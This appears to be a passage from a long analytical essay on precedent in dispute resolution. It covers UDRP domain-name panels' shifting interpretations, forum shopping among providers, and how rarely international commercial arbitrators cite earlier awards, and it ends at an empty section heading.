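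The Policy's text alone did not bring this about, since it had not changed since 1999 and Donahey had relied on it too. But the text gave his critics an argument that did not depend on anyone's national law or view of trademarks, because a panelist who wanted to follow *Octogen* had to explain away the word "and". In *Torus*, just over six months after *City Views*, another panel gave detailed reasons against the theory, which later panelists could cite.

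The Overview changed only after the panels had. Version 2.0, which WIPO published in March 2011, more than a year after *Torus*, still presented the theory as one that some panels had adopted. The ICA's complaint about this is a little unfair to WIPO, since a summary of panels' views should include a minority view while panelists still hold it. But the 2011 description stayed in place until the next edition, even as panels' views changed. The 2017 edition probably ended the theory's use, but panels had mostly abandoned it by then, and version 2.0 may have slowed them down.

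Panels still make limited use of both passages that Donahey and his followers relied on. If it is unclear why the respondent registered a name, and she then uses it to confuse customers for profit, panels may infer from the fourth example that she also registered it in bad faith. She can rebut the inference, as the farmer would by pointing to the date of her registration. Panels also cite paragraph 2 against registrants who deliberately fail to check whether the names they are buying match trademarks. In both situations the panel still considers the registrant's state of mind when she registered the name, which the *Octogen* reading had made unnecessary.

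### Amending the Policy instead

Abandoning *Octogen* left a problem unsolved. A web designer may register a client's trademark as a domain name with the client's consent, quarrel with the client years later, and then either withhold the name or use it to harm the business. Because he registered it in good faith, the client cannot win under the UDRP. *Octogen* itself was a dispute between former associates, according to the joint review that WIPO (2025) and the ICA published on December 2, 2025. The review team agreed that the decision did not fit the Policy's text, but also that nobody had since resolved the dilemma the panel faced.

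The team of 16 experts, who included panelists, lawyers for both sides, a registrant and a brand owner, discussed changing "and" to "and/or". Many favored the change because the policies of many national domain endings already require a complainant to show only bad-faith registration or bad-faith use, apparently with fair and successful results. They also expected the panels' case law to settle again eventually. Others thought the change would expand the Policy and might destabilize it for the sake of a small number of cases.

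They mainly feared for valuable names that people had registered honestly before the complainant had any trademark. Under an unrestricted "or", a trademark owner might attack such a name merely because the holder had offered it for sale, or because a page of automatic advertisements had happened to include one link related to the trademark. The second danger is realistic, since panels already hold registrants responsible for links that a registrar places on an unused page. If the farmer in the example had stopped updating her site and her registrar had filled it with advertisements for software, she might lose larkfield.com without having placed any of them herself.

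As a compromise, the team therefore recommended that ICANN study, in a separate work track, whether to introduce "and/or" for limited situations, with express safeguards for names registered in good faith. It discussed situations such as a former licensee, employee or web-hosting company keeping a name after the relationship ended. The team did not recommend the change itself. It received 80 comments on its earlier draft. Of those on this topic, only a small number defended the current rule as adequate, while others warned that leaving "and" alone would keep putting pressure on the system.

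That pressure matters because ICANN amends its policies slowly. Its review of the UDRP had not begun when the team reported. An earlier phase, which dealt with other trademark procedures, took more than four years, and ICANN had still not fully carried out the recommendations five years later. Panelists who see an obvious wrong cannot get the rule changed quickly, so some of them will be tempted to change it through interpretation, as Donahey was.

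### A critic at the company's own address

The dispute over criticism sites concerned the second element. Under the Policy, a respondent has a legitimate interest if she makes noncommercial or fair use of the name, without intending to mislead consumers for profit or to tarnish the trademark. In the 1999 report on which ICANN based the Policy, WIPO also said it would not consider registrations abusive if legitimate free speech justified them. Neither passage settles whether a critic's freedom covers only what she publishes on her site or also its address.

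By 2005 panels had given two answers, and in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Overview WIPO reported both:

- **View 1.** The right to criticize does not extend to registering a name that is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, or that suggests a connection with its owner. In version 2.0 WIPO softened this to "does not necessarily extend".
- **View 2.** A critic has a legitimate interest in using the trademark in her domain name, whether or not the name itself signals criticism, provided that the use is fair and noncommercial.

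Panelists who held View 1 looked mainly at the domain name. A visitor sees the address before the page, and may assume that trademark.com belongs to the trademark's owner. The owner also loses the email addresses that go with the name, which later panels treated as a harm in itself in cases about fan sites. Panelists who held View 2 looked mainly at the website. They could reply that any confusion ends as soon as the page loads, and that a critic forced to use a less obvious address will reach fewer of the people she wants to warn.

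WIPO and the ICA attribute the split between the two views to panels' differing ideas of what counts as legitimate under national law. American panelists in particular brought with them the US First Amendment's strong protection of speech, which a British or French panelist had no particular reason to adopt.

### One website under both views

Suppose a passenger hurt in a fall on a ferry registers tennock.org and uses it to collect accident reports about Tennock, the company that ran the ferry and owns the trademark. The site sells nothing and carries no advertising, and she explains at the top of the page that it is not the company's. Tennock files a complaint. Nobody disputes the first element, because the domain name is identical to the trademark.

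A View 1 panel decides whether the passenger has a legitimate interest by looking only at the address. She may criticize Tennock as harshly as she likes, but she has no legitimate interest in the name that Tennock's customers would use to look for the company. Tennock must still prove bad faith, which the panel can find in the same facts, since she knew the trademark and chose its exact form. Some panels discuss the second and third elements together. The panel orders the transfer.

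Before a View 2 panel, she wins at the second element. The panel finds that the page is genuine criticism, has no commercial purpose and clearly states who runs the site. It accepts that she has a legitimate interest, so she keeps the name and the panel doesn't have to decide whether she acted in bad faith.

The evidence and the text of the Policy are the same in both cases, and only the panelist has changed. CircleID's *Charting Balance Between Trademark Owners and Domain Name Holders* remarked that on some issues "it makes a difference which Panel is drawn". View 1 would have been harder to apply if the passenger had chosen tennocksucks.org. On a literal reading of that view she would lose that name too, because panels treat a trademark with an insult attached as confusingly similar to the trademark under the first element. WIPO resolved this point in version 3.0, which changes the results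 as follows.

| Name and parties | View 1 | View 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennock.org, neither party American | Transfer | She keeps it | Transfer, before most panels |
| tennock.org, both parties American | Transfer | She keeps it | Depends on the panel |
| tennocksucks.org | Transfer, if the panel reads View 1 literally | She keeps it | She keeps it |

### An attempt to settle the split by choice of law

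One panelist tried to keep both views and make the choice between them predictable. *Starkey v. Bradley* (2007) was Ringo Starr's complaint over ringostarr.mobi. Both sides were British, and the majority ordered a transfer. This panelist dissented because the complainant had accepted the jurisdiction of an American court for any later lawsuit. He reasoned that a panel should try to predict what that court would do, because if the panel decided differently, the loser could sue and undo the decision, and everyone would have wasted time and money.

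He then applied this approach as the only panelist in *Xtraplus v. Flawless Computers* (2007), over zipzoomflysucks.com, and in *Sermo v. CatalystMD* (2008), over sermosucks.com. He argued that parties would know in advance which country's law, and so which of WIPO's two views, was likely to apply. Without such a rule, he wrote, results would seem random and depend on who the panelist was. Under this approach, the injured passenger would keep tennock.org if the case pointed to an American court, even if both she and the ferry company were British.

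Other panelists objected that the Policy is the panels' "sole lodestar", a phrase from *Edmunds.com v. Ult. Search* (2002), and that tying outcomes to national courts would break the UDRP into a series of different systems. This objection seems sound, since the UDRP was meant to provide a single international procedure. But the panelist was right that national law was already influencing decisions. Panels that chose between View 1 and View 2 according to their own legal background were also applying national law, without telling the parties which country's.

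### The compromise of 2017 and *Dover Downs*

In section 2.6 of version 3.0, WIPO replaced the two views with a single account that leans toward View 1. Criticism must be genuine and noncommercial, and panels had often found that respondents were using free speech as a pretext for cybersquatting. A general right to criticize "does not necessarily extend" to a name identical to the trademark, or to a misspelling of it, because such a name creates an "impermissible risk of user confusion through impersonation". If the name adds a derogatory term, panels tend to find a legitimate interest when the site is noncommercial, fair and not misleading. Some also allow a little fundraising to cover the site's costs.

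WIPO noted an exception to the compromise. In certain cases where all the parties came from the United States, some panels applying First Amendment principles had let a critic keep a name identical to the trademark. This exception is narrower than the proposal in *Sermo* because it depends on where the parties are from, while the panelist in *Sermo* asked which court might later hear the case. Still, it left View 2 available for one group of cases.

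The panelist who wrote the *Starkey* dissent addressed the question again on May 22, 2019, in *Dover Downs v. Domains By Proxy*, over doverdownsnews.com. According to CircleID, he still defended the benefits of his approach but accepted that most panels had rejected it. He wrote that it was more important for the UDRP to have a consistent view than to let the schism "fester", because parties should be able to anticipate a result regardless of which panel they are assigned. He therefore supported the position in version 3.0.

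This is about as clear a case of precedent constraining a decision-maker as the UDRP offers. Many citations of the Overview come from panelists who would have reached the same result without it, but this panelist gave up an argument he still believed in because the others had settled on a different approach. He had always valued predictability, though, and had proposed his own rule for that reason. A panelist who cares less about consistency, or more about free speech, might not defer, and nobody could require him to.

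The settlement also had a drawback for respondents. CircleID suggested that they may have lost the benefit of the doubt, so that any uncertainty now favors the complainant, especially when the respondent does not reply. This is a particular concern for critics, who may not have a lawyer or know that they should explain why they chose their domain names.

### What is left of the split

WIPO moved further from national law in the current edition, version 3.1 of February 2026. It reports that panels "have increasingly found" that the right to criticize does not necessarily cover a name identical to the trademark, whereas in 2017 it wrote simply that panels "find" this. It adds that some cases between American parties have given particular weight to national law, but that the weight of authority "continues to move away" from this in favor of a uniform approach. The newer wording is more candid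 because it describes a shift that is still under way.

Version 3.1 also helps critics. Panels judge only whether the criticism is genuinely motivated, not whether it is accurate or defamatory. WIPO notes that criticism does not amount to tarnishment of a trademark, so trademark owners cannot cite a harsh review as tarnishment to show bad faith. If a domain name adds a word to the trademark that does not clearly signal criticism, panels make what WIPO calls a "holistic" assessment of the site. This leaves much to the panelist's judgment for names such as tennockreports.org, which a customer could mistake for the company's own.

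In their 2025 review, WIPO and the ICA noted that some observers still see differences among panelists, though a number of cases suggest that panels are converging. They called consistency desirable but thought it might "prove elusive", because the cases depend on their facts and national laws differ. The project team could not agree on whether the Policy's wording needed to change. It recommended another work track, in which ICANN would examine how panels apply the Policy to free speech and might codify their case law.

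The disagreement may have lasted partly because free speech seldom comes up in UDRP disputes, so panels have had fewer chances to answer one another than on questions such as added words or passive holding. The text is also less helpful here. Donahey's critics could point to the word "and", but panelists from either tradition can read "legitimate noncommercial or fair use" as favoring their own view.

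## Choosing the provider: forum shopping in domain-name disputes

As long as panelists disagree about questions such as criticism sites, it matters who appoints them. *Rough Justice* (Mueller, 2000) describes an irate customer of a car dealership called Quirk who registered eight names, including quirkautos.com, for a website criticizing the business. Quirk challenged the names in three complaints to the National Arbitration Forum (NAF), the American provider now known as Forum, and a different panelist decided each one. Two ordered transfers, and the third ruled for the customer because he considered the names part of criticism protected by the First Amendment.

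A trademark owner who files a UDRP complaint chooses the provider, and the provider appoints the panelist when only one hears the case. Complainants' fees make up most of a provider's UDRP income, so providers have a financial reason to keep trademark owners satisfied. A provider can do this by appointing panelists who tend to rule for complainants, without telling anyone how to rule. If trademark owners notice the pattern and file where they expect to win, a provider that appoints more skeptical panelists will lose business.

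The respondent's main protection is to ask for three panelists. According to CircleID's *8 Facts About 3-Member Panels in UDRP Cases* (2016), each side can then name three candidates, and the provider typically appoints one from each list. For the third seat, it proposes five people to both parties. This takes much of the choice away from the provider, but the respondent has to share the cost and still cannot move the case to another provider.

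### The first win rates

Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, and his students built a database of the UDRP's first year. To test for forum shopping, Mueller compared the 621 decisions that panels issued between December 1999 and June 2000 at the three providers with enough cases to study.

| | WIPO | NAF | eResolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases to October 2000 | 61% | 31% | 7% |
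| Decisions that complainants lost | 18% | 19% | 49% |
| Average days to a decision | 45 | 37 | 55 |
| Fee for one domain name | $1,000 | $750 | $750 |
| Complainants from outside the US | 40% | 8% | 37% |

Complainants lost about half their cases at eResolution, a Canadian provider, and most complainants chose other providers although it was among the cheapest. Nationality explained much of how WIPO and NAF divided the rest of the market. Mueller then ran a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the choice of provider when the others stayed fixed. For eResolution, the outcome of the case was a stronger predictor than the time it took, and nationality did not matter. He concluded that forum shopping existed "to some degree".

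That goes a little beyond what the regression can show. A complainant does not know how her case will end when she chooses a provider, so its outcome cannot have influenced her choice. The regression confirms that complainants at eResolution lost more often, even allowing for nationality and speed, but it does not show whether other complainants stayed away for that reason.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined the panelists as well as the providers. His study, *Fair.com?* (2001), reviewed all 3,094 decisions issued through July 7, 2001, and concluded that case allocation might be biased toward trademark holders. In *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001), which announced the study, he reported that complainants won just over 83 percent of cases before single panelists, whom the provider always chooses, and 60 percent before panels of three.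 Six people decided 512 of NAF's 966 single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94 percent of those 512.

WIPO spread its cases more widely. Its six busiest panelists took 17.2 percent of them, according to The Register's *Professor tears ICANN domain dispute policy to pieces*. But Geist also found that at least two panelists regarded as sympathetic to registrants had received none of WIPO's 1,629 single-panelist cases. Similarly, Mueller was on WIPO's list but had sat only when a respondent asked for him on a three-member panel.

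### Why raw win rates prove little

Geist's critics replied that he had not separated defended cases from those in which the respondent never answered. The objection is arithmetically sound. Suppose complainants win 95 percent of undefended cases and 50 percent of defended ones at every provider. Providers A and B each decide 1,000 cases, of which 800 are undefended at A and 400 at B. Complainants at A win 760 undefended and 100 defended cases, or 86 percent overall. At B they win 380 and 300, or 68 percent. A trademark lawyer who saw only the totals would send her clients to A, although their chances would be the same at B.

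Geist (2002), in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse*, tested whether different default rates explained the gaps between providers by splitting 4,332 decisions into undefended and defended cases. In undefended cases, complainants won 98 percent of the time at NAF, 92 percent at WIPO and 79 percent at eResolution. In defended cases, they won 69, 70 and 50 percent, respectively. Different default rates could not account for these gaps.

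The same problem can recur among the defended cases, though, because a response may be anything from an angry email to a well-documented defense. Suppose complainants at every provider win 80 percent of cases against weak defenses and 30 percent against strong ones. If 80 percent of the defenses at one provider are weak, complainants there win 70 percent of defended cases. If only 40 percent are weak at another, they win 50 percent. Those two win rates are Geist's figures for WIPO and eResolution, and the example produces them without any bias.

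Case mix could explain the difference only if strong defenses were three times as common at eResolution as at WIPO, which seems unlikely. A complainant with a weak case had no obvious reason to choose the provider where complainants lost most often, unless low fees attracted people who also spent less on preparing their complaints. Geist's second set of figures is much better evidence of a real difference between panels than the first, though it does not show which panels were reading the Policy correctly. Mueller thought that eResolution's panels kept closer to the Policy's wording.

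The gap in complainants' win rates between one and three panelists is harder to interpret, because the two groups of cases may differ. Geist found that the gap persisted in defended cases, where complainants won 68 percent before one panelist and 46 percent before three. But Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, endorse a conjecture by Christie that complainants ask for three panelists when they expect a close decision, and respondents do so when they have a viable defense. Panels of three would then see harder cases, and complainants would win fewer of them even if the same panelists decided every case.

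NAF's cases were concentrated among a few panelists, regardless of win rates. In 2002 Geist reported that NAF's six busiest panelists had decided 56.4 percent of its single-panelist cases, and that three of its busiest had never ruled for a registrant in 324 undefended cases. At NAF's average rate, registrants would have been expected to win six or seven of those. By 2010 one panelist had handled nearly 10 percent of almost 10,000 NAF cases, according to a study by Zak Muscovitch reported in Geist's *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (2010).

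WIPO's spokesman, Roache-Turner, told Domain Name Wire that none of WIPO's most frequently appointed panelists came close to the NAF shares, and that their transfer rates were well within the average (*WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum. Why?*). Domain Name Wire added that WIPO's busiest panelists may find for complainants less often because they get more contentious cases. So a panelist's record, like a provider's, depends partly on the cases she receives.

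### What data would separate bias from case mix

Randomly assigning complaints to providers would be the best test of why their win rates differ. Each provider would then receive a similar mix of cases, so any lasting difference in win rates would have to come from the panels or the providers' procedures. Mueller rejected random assignment as a permanent remedy because a slow or expensive provider would keep receiving its share of cases. But a trial with a few hundred complaints would be enough to detect a gap as large as eResolution's.

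Without a lottery to assign disputes to providers, researchers would have to compare similar disputes. Independent readers, unaware of the provider or the result, could grade each dispute on whether the name was older than the trademark, whether it was an ordinary word, how the respondent used it and how well she documented her defense. Ideally, they would work from the parties' filings, because a panelist who has decided to order a transfer will naturally emphasize the facts that support it. However, providers publish only the decisions. During the joint review by WIPO and the ICA, one commenter proposed making all case files public, but the review team expected serious problems with personal data and business secrets.

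Researchers would also need to know about the cases that never reached a decision. A complainant who receives a strong response may withdraw, which removes a probable loss for complainants from the provider's record. Nearly a fifth of WIPO's cases have no published decision, compared with about a tenth of Forum's, and Adjibi and colleagues attribute this mainly to withdrawals and settlements. WIPO usually requires the consent of a respondent who has come forward before a complainant can withdraw, while some other providers apparently do not. The joint review recommended that every provider require both parties' consent.

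Some panelists sit for several providers. If a panelist ruled for complainants more often at one provider than at another in comparable cases, her general outlook could not explain the difference. If her rulings were similar at both but the providers' overall results still differed, the more likely cause would be their choice of other panelists.

### What happened to eResolution

eResolution stopped accepting UDRP cases at the end of 2001. Its market share had shrunk until the fees no longer covered its costs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO*. Its president, Karim Benyekhlef, said that the company had in effect been "financing the legitimisation of a system we knew badly needed change". ICANN's announcement, carried by APTLD, an association of Asian and Pacific domain registries, gave only "economic reasons". Geist called eResolution the first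 provider to fall victim to forum shopping.

Both accounts may be true. A 7 percent share of the 2,166 cases filed by November 2000 is about 150 cases. At $750 each, they would have brought in less than $115,000 to pay staff and panelists. A provider with such low fees would have struggled on so few cases whatever the reason for the shortage, and eResolution was also the slowest of the three. But if trademark owners avoided it because they lost there, neither lower fees nor better-reasoned decisions would have brought them back.

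eResolution's departure also affected the case law. A provider with more cases publishes more decisions, so its panels' views make up more of what later panelists read and cite. Once eResolution left, anyone who agreed with its stricter reading had fewer new decisions to cite. The most influential decisions already favored complainants. *Success by Default* (Mueller 2002) found that complainants had won all 20 of the cases that panelists most often cited as precedents, and that the respondent had failed to appear in 16.

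### The latest figures by provider

Adjibi and colleagues counted 116,341 disputes filed with the five current providers up to August 18, 2024. WIPO had 60 percent, Forum 33 percent, the Czech Arbitration Court 4 percent and the Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre 3 percent. The Canadian provider CIIDRC had only 187 cases. WIPO and Forum, then called NAF, had almost the same shares as these in Mueller's first count.

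To study outcomes, they extracted details from the 90,153 decisions available in English. With a single panelist, complainants won over 95 percent of undefended cases at most providers, and more than 70 percent of defended cases at every provider except CIIDRC, where they won 63.2 percent of a small number of decisions. With three panelists, complainants won less than 50 percent of defended cases. Because the large providers' results are so close, recent comparisons of market shares with win rates have been inconclusive.

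The team therefore looked at lawyers, who file more often than most trademark owners and depend on their results. About half of the disputes in which the complainant had a lawyer came from lawyers or firms that always used the same provider, or did so with one exception. Nearly all the others came from firms that alternated between providers. For each alternating firm, the team trained a model to predict which provider it would choose from facts such as the number of names, where the parties were, and the firm's recent win rate and average waiting time at each provider. For 169 of 291 such firms, the predicted chance of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past success there. Another 62 firms had moved to a new provider immediately after a loss. Together, the two groups handled 26,977 disputes, about a third of those in which the complainant had a lawyer.

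This is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate, because it includes every dispute that an alternating firm in this group handled, although the average correlation was only 0.35. A firm that sends its simplest cases to one provider will win more there and also file there more often, even if it never considers bias. And because complainants win so often, one unlucky loss can noticeably change a small firm's quarterly win rate. Two decades earlier, Kesan and Gallo had used a similar method and found that complainants' choices depended on past win rates and speed. Donahey and others had disputed Geist's claim of forum shopping. The new evidence makes it hard to argue that results play no part in the choice, but it does not show that any provider has adjusted its panels to attract business.

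### What holds the providers together

ICANN stated in a 2013 memo, reproduced in TheDomains' *The ICA Forces ICANN to Issue a Status Report on UDRP/URS Providers* (2013), that uniform operation of the UDRP requires two documents, the Policy and the Rules. The memo leaves each provider to maintain its own supplemental rules. Beyond the Policy and the Rules, providers share little except some panelists and the habit of citing the WIPO Overview, which summarizes only WIPO decisions. They have no common procedure for accrediting panelists, renewing or withdrawing accreditation, or requiring further training.

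Panelists may also represent clients in other UDRP cases. Adjibi and colleagues looked up the 20 most active panelists at each provider and identified 46 intellectual-property lawyers among them. Eighteen of these lawyers belonged to firms that had represented complainants, in 2,925 disputes altogether. Only nine disputes involved direct overlap, in which a panelist decided the case of a company that the panelist's firm went on to represent, on average about three years later.

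Persuasive precedent creates a conflict of interest that such a count would not reveal. A lawyer who usually acts for trademark owners may, as a panelist, write a decision that her firm can cite for a different client. She can have an interest in the rule even if she favors neither party. Parties could at least take this into account if providers published each panelist's work as counsel alongside her decisions.

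### The proposals of December 2025

The joint review by WIPO and the ICA addressed the lack of common standards, and its team unanimously recommended exploring a summary of case law for all providers that would build on the Overview. Practitioners would develop the summary as they had the review, outside ICANN's formal policy process but with advice from people who use the UDRP. Commenters supported the idea but disagreed about whether the summary should bind panels or only guide them.

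A binding summary would make the choice of provider matter less, at least on questions it answered clearly. It would also make mistakes harder to correct. Panels could abandon the *Octogen* theory before WIPO revised the Overview only because the Overview did not bind them. The drafters of a binding summary would also, in effect, be making rules without going through ICANN's process for changing the Policy. A nonbinding guide for all providers avoids both difficulties, and if its drafters had to survey Forum's decisions as well as WIPO's, they would have a better basis for calling a view the consensus.

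The team made less progress on panelists. Some people wanted automatic rotation, which would remove much of a provider's discretion, while others preferred to match panelists to cases by expertise, nationality and language. The team asked whether banning panelists from also acting as counsel would leave too few experts, and whether the ban would extend to everyone at a panelist's firm. It also worried that lawyers might evade a ban by filing under a colleague's name, and that solo practitioners and their smaller clients would suffer most. It concluded that consensus would be difficult and suggested only continuing education and perhaps a procedure for raising concerns about a panelist's performance.

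An appeals layer had unanimous support in principle. WIPO had advised against one in 1999 because losing parties could go to a national court, but the team heard that courts in some countries may not accept such a case. The team's members disagreed over the details, above all whether a ruling on appeal should only correct the original decision or also bind later panels. Some doubted that correcting individual decisions would justify the expense. Under one possible design, parties could appeal only decisions made by a single panelist, and three panelists from a special list of the most experienced would hear the appeal.

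Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, already allows appeals in its own dispute service. In 2024 the parties appealed only 4 of 237 decisions. The team understood that Nominet did not regard this as a sign of failure because, in its view, the possibility of an appeal discourages wrong decisions, and the appeals have helped to settle the case law. The low number fits that explanation, but it could also mean that many losers find an appeal too expensive or had no real defense. At the same rate, the UDRP would have about 140 appeals a year, which could settle many disputed questions within a few years.

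Mueller objected in 2000 that appeals would add cost and delay without addressing forum shopping, unless the respondent could choose where to appeal. This seems too strong if one appeals body serves every provider, because a respondent who lost before a panelist favorable to trademark owners could then appeal to people the complainant had not chosen, even indirectly. Mueller preferred to let registrars choose the provider, because registrars want to please both trademark owners and registrants. Adjibi and colleagues suggest that ICANN reconsider this idea, but note that one complaint may cover names from several registrars.

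These remain proposals to ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization, which develops policy for generic domains. If it introduced appeals, it would have to decide who runs them. The review team warned that several appeals providers might contradict one another, and it discussed a single board under one body such as WIPO. A single board would avoid conflicts between providers, but if WIPO ran it, WIPO would administer appeals from the decisions of its competitors' panels.

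## Commercial arbitration: few citations and mostly unpublished awards

ICANN requires every UDRP provider to publish its decisions. In international commercial arbitration, where companies from different countries settle contract disputes, the award usually goes only to the parties. Outsiders may see it if one side takes it to court, or if an arbitral institution later publishes an extract. Arbitrators also seldom cite one another's awards. The evidence only partly supports the obvious explanation, that they cannot cite awards they have not read.

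### From the clause to the award

Weidemaier gives the example of an American importer that refused to pay sales commissions to its purchasing agent in Hong Kong. Their contract might choose English law and send disputes to three arbitrators in London under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organization based in Paris. The agent files a request with the ICC and nominates an arbitrator. The importer answers and nominates another, and the ICC normally appoints the third, who presides.

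The importer may first object that it never agreed to arbitrate, perhaps because a subsidiary signed the contract. The arbitrators rule on this objection themselves, although a court may reconsider it later. They then decide procedural questions, such as which internal documents each side must hand over and whether the agent must deposit money in case it loses and owes costs. The ICC's rules leave much of this to the arbitrators, so a past award can help a lawyer who has few rules to argue from. Strong (2025) notes that advocates have traditionally been advised to support certain procedural decisions with comparative material from specialist reporters and commentary.

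Once the tribunal turns to whether the commissions are due, both sides cite English statutes and judgments, but most of the argument is about emails, invoices and what the witnesses remember. A past award would help only if another tribunal had interpreted similar wording. After the hearing, the arbitrators draft an award, which the ICC reviews before they sign it. If the agent wins and the importer still refuses to pay, the agent can ask an American court to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958, and the court will not reconsider whether the commissions were due.

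### How often arbitrators cite other awards

The usual starting point is *Arbitral Precedent*, a lecture by the Geneva law professor Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler (2007). It examined 100 awards that applied the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a 1980 treaty that sets common rules for many cross-border sales. Only six of them cited other awards. In a separate survey of ICC awards, about 15 percent did, and most of the citations concerned jurisdiction and procedure.

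Weidemaier reports both figures but does not say how the researchers selected the awards. Even if the 100 sales awards had been a random sample, finding citations in six would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. The more serious problem is that the researchers could count only public awards unless an institution opened its archives. Counts of public awards probably overstate how often arbitrators cite one another, because arbitrators may cite more when they expect publication and editors tend to choose awards that raise a point of law. Counts based on extracts could be too low, because an editor may cut the passage that contains the citation.

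The figure for sales awards is surprisingly low, because Article 7 of the CISG requires whoever interprets the treaty to consider the need for uniform application. Most scholars take this to mean that judges and arbitrators should look at decisions from other countries as persuasive precedent, according to Regulating for Globalization's *A potentially greater role of arbitral awards in shaping the CISG* (2020). Awards were not especially hard to find, either. They made up over a quarter of the 2,000 decisions in Pace University's public database on the treaty by late 2008, and 914 of 2,766 by May 2012 (Janssen and Spilker, 2013). But the database still held about two court judgments for every award, and a lawyer who finds a judgment on her point has little reason to cite an award as well.

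*Judging-Lite* (Weidemaier 2012) is a later and larger count, but it covers only arbitration within the United States. Weidemaier coded 848 published awards from four kinds of arbitration and recorded whether the arbitrators cited any earlier judgment or award in explaining their decisions. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Type of dispute | Awards | Cited any judgment or award | Cited at least one award |
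|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 231 | 66.7% | 0.9% |
| Class action | 206 | 71.8% | 11.7% |
| Labor (union contracts) | 208 | 48.6% | 41.3% |
| Securities | 203 | 1.0% | 1.0% at most |

Employment arbitration is the most useful comparison for commercial arbitration, because arbitrators in both mostly apply law that courts have developed. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) had published reasoned employment awards in a searchable database since 2000, yet only two of the 231 awards studied cited another award. In a closer study of 25 discrimination cases, awards with any citations cited judicial opinions about 25 times on average and other awards 0.2 times. So publishing commercial awards would not by itself make arbitrators cite them.

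The class-action awards are closer to the ICC sample. According to *Do Arbitrators Follow the Law?*, the AAA requires arbitrators to explain in published decisions whether a contract permits a class action, to protect class members who take no part in the case. About one in eight class-action awards cited another award, and Weidemaier found that these citations tended to concern contract interpretation or arbitral procedure, not the meaning of statutes. None of the awards he studied came from international commercial arbitration, but both samples fit his earlier hypothesis that arbitrators cite one another mainly to fill gaps.

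### Kaufmann-Kohler's argument

Kaufmann-Kohler did not think that commercial arbitrators were neglecting a duty, because the more developed a legal system is, the less it needs arbitrators to make rules. On the limited evidence that Weidemaier reviewed, national law governs most commercial arbitrations. If English courts have already decided when an agent earns a commission, for example, an arbitrator's opinion on the point adds little.

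She then described commercial disputes as "most often fact and contract-driven". Each one concerns its own facts and a contract the parties negotiated for their own needs, so the next tribunal will face different facts and wording. She therefore concluded that commercial arbitration has no need to develop consistent rules through awards. That would explain why arbitrators rarely cite earlier awards.

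Mondaq's *Christmas Precedents* (2018) defends the same position, drawing on English practice. Courts settled the basic principles of contract law more than a century ago, in cases about horses and the repair of water mills, so competent lawyers on opposite sides usually agree about the law and argue about how it applies to the facts. An earlier award is of little use to them because it mostly records how another tribunal resolved different facts.

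One objection to Kaufmann-Kohler's point about unique disputes is that English judges also decide cases about one-off contracts, and lawyers still treat their decisions as precedent. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitral Precedent in England and Wales* notes that a claim arriving 45 days late might look trivial but could raise an important question about time limits. The post also offers another explanation for the lack of arbitral precedent, which is that arbitrators apply the law as it stands and do not try to draw a general rule from new facts, so a later tribunal finds little in the award to adapt. This seems right, but it may partly be a result of confidentiality, since an arbitrator has no reason to spend the parties' money on formulating a rule that no one outside the case will read.

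Costa e Silva, de Macedo Vitorino and Lira de Almeida (2018) argue in *Arbitral Precedent* that arbitrators who apply a country's law help to create it, just as judges do, because they have to interpret it. In their view, a decision's authority comes from its reasoning, whatever the rank of the person who gave it, so there should be no distinction between binding and persuasive precedent. The first part of their argument is convincing, because a good award on an unsettled point can help a judge as well as an arbitrator. But the conclusion goes too far. As they acknowledge, binding decisions from higher courts spare judges from examining every past case and make the law more predictable, and good reasoning cannot do that when two well-reasoned awards conflict.

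### Where arbitrators build on earlier awards

Kaufmann-Kohler's argument is about the typical dispute. It is weaker where national law gives no clear answer or where the same question recurs in many contracts. Both are often true when a company that did not sign a contract wants to use the contract's arbitration clause, or when another party tries to bring that company into the arbitration.

The best-known award on this question is *Dow Chemical v. Isover Saint Gobain* (1982), which Weidemaier cites as an example of commercial arbitrators engaging with other awards. Two companies in the Dow group had contracts with a French distributor. The group's American parent and a French subsidiary, neither of which had signed the contracts, joined them as claimants in an ICC arbitration. The tribunal let the non-signatories stay over the distributor's objection because they had taken part in negotiating,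 performing and ending the contracts, and because the group formed a single economic reality. It wrote that the decisions of ICC tribunals gradually create a case law that arbitrators should take into account. The Paris Court of Appeal refused to set the award aside in 1983.

Later tribunals discussed this "group of companies" doctrine often enough for it to become a standard argument. But in *Peterson Farms v. C&M Farming* (2004), an English judge held that the doctrine was not part of English law and set aside part of an award that relied on it. So Kaufmann-Kohler's point about national law still holds where a court has ruled clearly. Elsewhere arbitrators have more freedom, because they rule on their own jurisdiction first and generally do so without applying any one country's law, as the Wolters Kluwer post in favor of publication observes.

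Standard contracts are the clearest exception to the premise that each contract is particular. FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes forms that builders and their clients use in many countries. Under its 1999 forms, a contractor who wanted more time or money had to notify the client within 28 days or lose the claim. Tribunals hearing disputes about a dam in one country and a motorway in another may therefore both have to decide when the 28 days began. The contents of *Precedent in International Arbitration*, listed by ILReports (2008), include a chapter by Christopher Seppala on the development of a case law under FIDIC contracts. National law still limits how far one award can guide the next, since some legal systems will enforce a strict time limit and others may relax it on grounds of good faith.

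Shared wording doesn't always lead arbitrators to cite one another, though. In the employment cases that Weidemaier studied, arbitrators sometimes had to interpret company policies that covered large numbers of workers, but with one or two minor exceptions they did not cite past awards on the same policy. Construction may differ because a fairly specialized group of lawyers and engineers handles the disputes and treats the FIDIC forms as a subject in their own right.

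### Review, guidelines and the people who decide

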